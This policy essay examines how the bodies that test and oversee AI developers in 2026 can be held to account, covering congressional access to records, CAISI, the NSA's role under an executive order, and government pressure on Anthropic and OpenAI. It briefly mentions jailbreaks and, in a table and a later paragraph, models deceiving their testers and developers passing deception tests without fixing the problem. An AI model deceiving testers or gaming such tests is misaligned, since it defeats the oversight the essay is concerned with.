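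In July 2026, *Fed officials mishandled sensitive information* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve's inspector general had faulted the central bank for failing to keep critical economic information from "foreign adversaries". That does not make Congress any safer, but it weakens the assumption that a secret is secure until a legislator sees it. The more practical way to limit leaks is to send committees records without the banks' names and let a few staff read the full versions on the agency's premises. When the FDIC removed banks' names in 2014, House staff could still identify the officials responsible and quote their emails.

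Minority members' access is the weakest part of the system. In 1979 a federal appeals court ruled that the clause about Congress in the Freedom of Information Act covers individual members acting in their official capacity. The Justice Department has long disagreed. Under its policy, only a chamber, a committee, a subcommittee or a chair acting with delegated authority can use the formal process for obtaining records. Agencies may give other members' requests "due weight and sympathetic consideration" (Justice Department, 2019).

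James Leach, the senior Republican on the House Banking Committee, asked two agencies for everything they held on Madison Guaranty, a failed savings institution linked to President Clinton's former business partner. They released more than 8,000 pages but withheld the documents they could have kept from the public, while acknowledging that they would give those documents to the committee or its chair. Leach sued. In *Leach v. Resolution Trust Corp*, the federal judge Charles Richey (1994) declined to rule on the law because he held that Leach's real dispute was with colleagues who would not support his request. Two months later the Republicans won the House, and Leach became the committee's chairman in January 1995. A change of majority can give a member this access, but a bank customer could go out of business while waiting for one.

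A 1928 law gives the minority another route by letting any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, demand information from an agency. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let stand a decision allowing such members to sue, and a judge defending the decision said the right did not depend on whether a committee decided to investigate. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment in 2023 after the members dropped their case, so agencies can again dispute whether the right is enforceable.

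Any member of Congress can still write to an inspector general, who has access to the files whichever party runs the House, but the member receives a report rather than the documents. *Turning transparency into secrecy*, an article by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, recommends adding "or any member thereof" to the clause about Congress. The House has passed this change, but it has not become law. It would open supervisory files to all 535 voting members, which makes the worry about leaks much more serious. Giving the senior minority member of each responsible committee the same access as the chair, under the same confidentiality rules, would remove most of the majority's control over what Congress learns while adding only one reader per committee and a few staff.

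## Checks on the bodies that oversee AI developers

An AI overseer is a public body, or an outside assessor with a public role, that sees AI developers' confidential information in order to check the developers. Several were operating in the United States and Europe in late 2026. Most had started within the previous four years, and most depended on the developers' consent. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has legal powers to examine and sanction a firm. Improper pressure is still a risk when developers consent, because the government that asks to test a company's models also buys AI, controls exports and can create difficulties for the company in other ways.

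### Who sees developers' secrets, and under what rules

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American models before and after release. According to NIST's notice of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do for an attacker. Officials from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

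The notice announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI without reproducing them. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither the notice nor the report mentions a rule about what staff must record when they ask a developer to change something, or when an outsider may read that record.

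The centre has since become more secretive. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the same Associated Press investigation, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A law restricts White House requests for tax audits, but no similar law covers White House requests to test, or stop testing, a particular company's model.

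The Commerce Department's inspector general can read the centre's files and question its staff. Unlike the Treasury secretary, the Secretary of Commerce has no power to halt an inquiry. But the inspector general has no authority over White House staff, and the president can dismiss him or her.

The Freedom of Information Act should give the public more access to the centre's records than to a bank supervisor's, because Exemption 8 applies only to agencies that oversee financial institutions. The centre would rely mainly on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency has obtained from someone else. Much of what a developer submits for testing would probably qualify. Most of a letter asking a developer to delay a release probably would not qualify, because it is mostly the government's own words. A requester would have a better claim to that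 letter than Coinbase had to the pause letters, unless an official had classified it.

Classification became more likely in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access before the model goes to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order includes nondisclosure terms to protect the developer but does not provide for a contact log, later publication or outside review.

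The NSA can keep more from the public than a bank supervisor can, because a 1959 law lets it withhold almost anything about its activities, classified or not. The Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense (now also called the Department of War) share the main work under the order. The head of each can stop an inspector general's inquiry on certain grounds, such as protecting intelligence.

The order also required a voluntary framework for AI testing. The White House finished it on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer's customers and competitors therefore could not check whether officials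 were following their own rules.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Commerce centre, did not sign. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to "aim" for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The published commitments don't mention who, apart from the board committee, will read the results.

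A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, negotiated those dates. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that he would also temporarily run the office of the national cyber director. The NSA's director must consult that office before designating a model, so one appointee now leads the task force, the wider intelligence community and an office consulted on designations.

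Anthropic and OpenAI have also given private assessors inside access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station at large banks. Anthropic may demand narrow redactions but may not veto a report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential material and ask them to delay publication. Both companies' terms are clearer about publication than anything the US government has released about its own testing. But each developer chose its assessors, who cannot order it to do anything.

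The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department and tests models by agreement with their developers. No statute defines its powers. If the department refuses a freedom-of-information request, the requester can complain without charge to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can order release. In the United States the requester has to sue. The UK exemptions cover trade secrets, information given in confidence and anything that comes from the intelligence agencies. British departments normally transfer records worth keeping to the National Archives within 20 years of their creation.

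The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines, which the EU's courts can review. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for what they strictly need, and delete the data once they no longer need it. The deletion rule protects developers from theft, but it would make delayed publication impossible if it also applied to officials' own letters. The Commission should therefore make clear that the rule covers only what developers hand over.

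A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but starting in 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with the information anonymised and combined. Readers will often be able to guess which developer had an incident because the law covers only a handful of them, whereas the same approach would hide a bank's identity among thousands.

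### Three cases of pressure in 2026

Early in the year, the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over a contract. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials replied that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military work. In February the department designated the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage government systems. Any customer may reject a supplier's terms, but the designation also discouraged the department's other contractors from using Anthropic's models.

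On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. Futurum's *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* (2026), an analyst firm's commentary, reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign national, even one inside the United States, could access Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

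Anthropic announced the order the same day. It understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In a statement in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*, it called the finding narrow and warned that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It also considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

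The government disclosed much less. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and the stated ground was national security. But the department did not publish the letter, its detailed reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Just Security's best guess was that the legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department regularly uses that law to "inform" chip makers privately that they need a licence for certain Chinese customers, though it had never sent such a broad order.

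If that guess is right, Anthropic had little chance of a normal court challenge, because the 2018 law exempts the department's decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticized the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions by 1 July.

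Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for the contract dispute. The known facts fit both that explanation and sincere alarm about hacking. To judge between the two, a reader would need the letter and evidence of how officials treated other companies' models with similar weaknesses.

Two weeks after that letter, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small number of government-approved partners, according to a source cited in CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Officials reportedly thought the model was about as capable as the two Anthropic models they had just restricted.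 NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would comply for now, but that government vetting should not become the default because it keeps useful tools from the people who defend computer systems.

This is the AI case that most resembles the Chicago one. The executive order of 2 June, then little more than three weeks old, expressly stated that it gave nobody the authority to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. The White House could only make a request, but that was enough because OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products. A prospective customer whom officials turned down would, like the payday lender, have had no published criteria to meet and no decision to appeal.

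The public learned of both June cases much sooner than of the pause letters, which took 19 months to surface. Anthropic could announce its directive, and OpenAI confirmed its restricted launch after the press had obtained Altman's message. An AI overseer should therefore not copy the bank rule that stops a firm from disclosing what its supervisor has asked for. The freedom to disclose cannot replace a log, because a developer may still keep quiet to stay on good terms with officials.

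### How long the secrets stay dangerous

The Commerce letter probably specified which models it covered, what the company had to do and under which law, and perhaps how the jailbreak worked. Only the jailbreak details could have helped an attacker. The table sorts secrets of this kind by how long they stay dangerous.

| Secret | Who could misuse it | How long the danger lasts | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
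| Date, participants and subject of a meeting | Competitors, if it hints at a new product | Days or weeks | Monthly |
| An official's request, with its reason and legal basis | Hardly anyone, once technical details are out | Very short | After 30 days |
| A developer's release plans | Competitors and investors | Until launch or cancellation | At launch, or after one year at most |
| A safety finding, such as a model deceiving its testers | Developers who want to pass the test without fixing the problem | Months for the finding, longer for the test questions | The finding with the model's release; the questions after testers retire them |
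| A security flaw or jailbreak | Criminals and hostile states | Until the developer fixes it in every model still in use | After the fix, with an outside review every 90 days until then |
| A weapons-relevant result | Hostile states and terrorists | Possibly decades | No fixed date; a regular outside review |

The 30-day delay before publishing an official's request is shorter than the 180 days that seemed right for a letter to a bank, because a developer has no depositors who might panic. Leaving out the firm's name would also achieve much less here than in banking, so there is little to gain by waiting until an anonymous version is safe. Officials would need to put technical details in a separate annex from the start. Otherwise they would have a reason to classify the whole letter.

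A test of whether a model deceives people becomes less useful once its questions are public, because they may end up in the next model's training data. But an overseer can publish that a model failed, and roughly how, while it keeps using the test.

The 90-day review for security flaws is modeled on software security, where researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. This is harder to apply to AI models because the same jailbreak may work on several developers' models, and a developer that has fixed its own may not know that others are still exposed. Since nobody can be sure when such a case has ended, the outside reviewer needs the power to release any information that has become harmless.

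On 5 December, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies disclosed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They said that there was no immediate threat, that the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected, and that both companies would switch to those standards sooner than planned. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods.

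Withholding the methods is easy to defend because an attacker who recorded encrypted messages years ago might use them to read those messages, even after everyone has switched encryption. A fixed release date would therefore be risky. But withholding the methods means ordinary readers have to take the reassurances on trust. For secrets like this, publication can cover only the existence of the result and the identity of whoever checked it. Someone with clearance who does not report to the officials involved has to do the rest of the check.

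### Five kinds of misuse

An AI overseer could go wrong in at least five ways, each of which has happened, or plausibly happened, in bank supervision. The ratings below are judgements based on the banking cases and adjusted for what the AI bodies' rules allow. They assume that each check exists in a reasonably strong form, which is not true for most AI overseers.

| Misuse | Contact log with an outside reader | Publication after a delay | Information request or lawsuit | Inspector general | Legislature |
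|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official acts on personal views | Good: it records the name, reason and legal basis | Fair: it may deter, but it comes late | Fair for letters, useless for unrecorded calls | Good: can read emails and question people | Fair: can ask for an inquiry |
| Staff follow an unwritten preference from the top | Fair: it shows a pattern but not its source | Fair: outsiders can compare companies | Weak: there is no order to ask for | Fair: can find the belief, seldom the cause | Fair: can question the leaders in public |
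| Political leaders direct the overseer against a developer | Good if staff must log who instructed them | Weak for White House records, fair for the overseer's | Weak: the president's close advisers are exempt | Weak: the president can dismiss the inspector general | Good if the other party controls a chamber, weak otherwise |
| New leaders release records selectively | Fair: numbered entries reveal what is missing | Good: the date does not depend on who is in charge | Fair: others can request the rest | Fair: can check the release against the files | Weak: the majority may like the selection |
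| Closeness buys leniency | Weak unless it also covers what developers ask for | Good: readers can compare old findings with later incidents | Weak: nobody knows what to ask for | Fair, usually after something has failed | Fair, usually after something has failed |

A log works best as a check on a single official, because that person has to commit to a reason. In the Commerce case, the entry would have had to include whether similar models had the same weakness, and an outside reader could have asked for the evidence. Inspector-general review also works well for individual officials, as the FDIC audit of five named officials showed.

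The same auditors had more trouble with an understanding that nobody had written down. Such an understanding could easily form at the Commerce testing centre, where staff would learn through an informal line to the White House which companies are in favour, without anyone issuing an instruction. The best evidence would be a comparison of how often the centre asked developers with similar test results to delay releases. If it asked one far more often than another, the log would show it, even if no single entry looked improper. With so few developers, though, a handful of entries could produce a lopsided pattern by chance.

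Existing checks are weakest against political direction. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest advisers. Under the Presidential Records Act, people can start requesting those advisers' records five years after a president leaves office, and the president may withhold some kinds for up to 12 years. Messages from the current White House about GPT-5.6 would open to requests in January 2034 at the earliest. A log kept by the oversight body that receives the instructions is a quicker check, if the law requires staff to record every instruction about a particular company and send each entry to someone the president does not control.

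Congress has an unusually good right of access to export-control information. The 2018 law requires the Commerce Department to give information it obtains under the law to the responsible committees if either the chair or the senior minority member asks. Minority members have no such right to bank files. The export-control rule would be a good model for AI oversight generally, and much better than briefing a few party leaders who may not consult their staff. One gap is that a letter the department wrote is arguably not information it "obtained".

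The FDIC's release of its crypto correspondence suggests that new leaders might disclose records selectively. A later administration could publish the letter to Anthropic, which would embarrass its predecessor, without disclosing its own calls. An automatic publication date prevents this only if the records still exist, and the pressure on OpenAI seems to have come from the White House, where an AI overseer's record-keeping rules would not apply.

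Leniency toward developers leaves the fewest traces. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that Trump was due to sign a more ambitious version of the June order on 21 May. He rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The advice may have been good, and giving it was lawful, but the public learned of it only through press reports. A log limited to officials' demands on companies would not have included it. A rule like the Federal Communications Commission's, which requires outsiders to report such contacts, would fit better.

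The auditors that companies hire under the accord face the same problem. Each company selects and presumably pays its own auditor, and the published deadlines came out of a meeting between the companies and the task force. Publishing the audit findings with each model release would let readers compare them with later failures. An auditor who had missed an obvious weakness would then lose some reputation, and that risk is probably a stronger incentive than any voluntary pledge.

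### Proposals, and doubts about the bank model

Proposals for continuous supervision predate the present US arrangements. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) suggested safety standards, reporting duties and supervisory authorities with enforcement powers, and possibly licences. *From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 2024) recommended that regulators begin with high-level principles and watch closely how developers apply them. Bank supervision works roughly this way, and the approach gives officials the same kind of discretion that the FDIC misused. According to the Congressional Research Service, one bill in Congress would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft covers transparency and security testing.

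In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the June order has the NSA's director both help set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. She proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each partner does.

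Published criteria would have helped in the GPT-5.6 case, because a rejected customer could have cited them. The assessors would help less against political pressure. Liu argues that they are independent because developers do not fund them, which makes them a good protection against leniency. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and was in open conflict with Anthropic earlier in the year. An assessor with a secure contract and the right to send dissenting findings to Congress would be harder to pressure.

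Others doubt the whole approach. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that licensing AI would concentrate the industry in fewer companies and could make it less secure. Anthropic and OpenAI have both objected to ad hoc government control over releases. They have an obvious interest in doing so, but Anthropic is right that officials should apply the same rule to jailbreaks of every company's models.

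The bank model may also not transfer for practical reasons. AI developers do not face the danger of a run, so a blanket exemption like Exemption 8 would be hard to justify. Statistical methods that suit thousands of banks, such as random samples of examination files, have little value with a handful of companies. Bank supervisors have figures for capital and bad loans that outsiders can check, whereas AI has few agreed measures of safety, and the most important American measure is classified.

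The biggest difference from bank supervision may be that the government wants to use the product. A bank examiner has no use for the bank's loans, but three days after the June order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA will therefore be judging products it also wants to use, and a developer in a dispute over military contracts may wonder whether an official is acting as an evaluator or a customer. The Commerce Department buys far less AI, but it controls exports. A developer that gives the department's testers a model without safeguards has to consider that another office there can take the model off the market.
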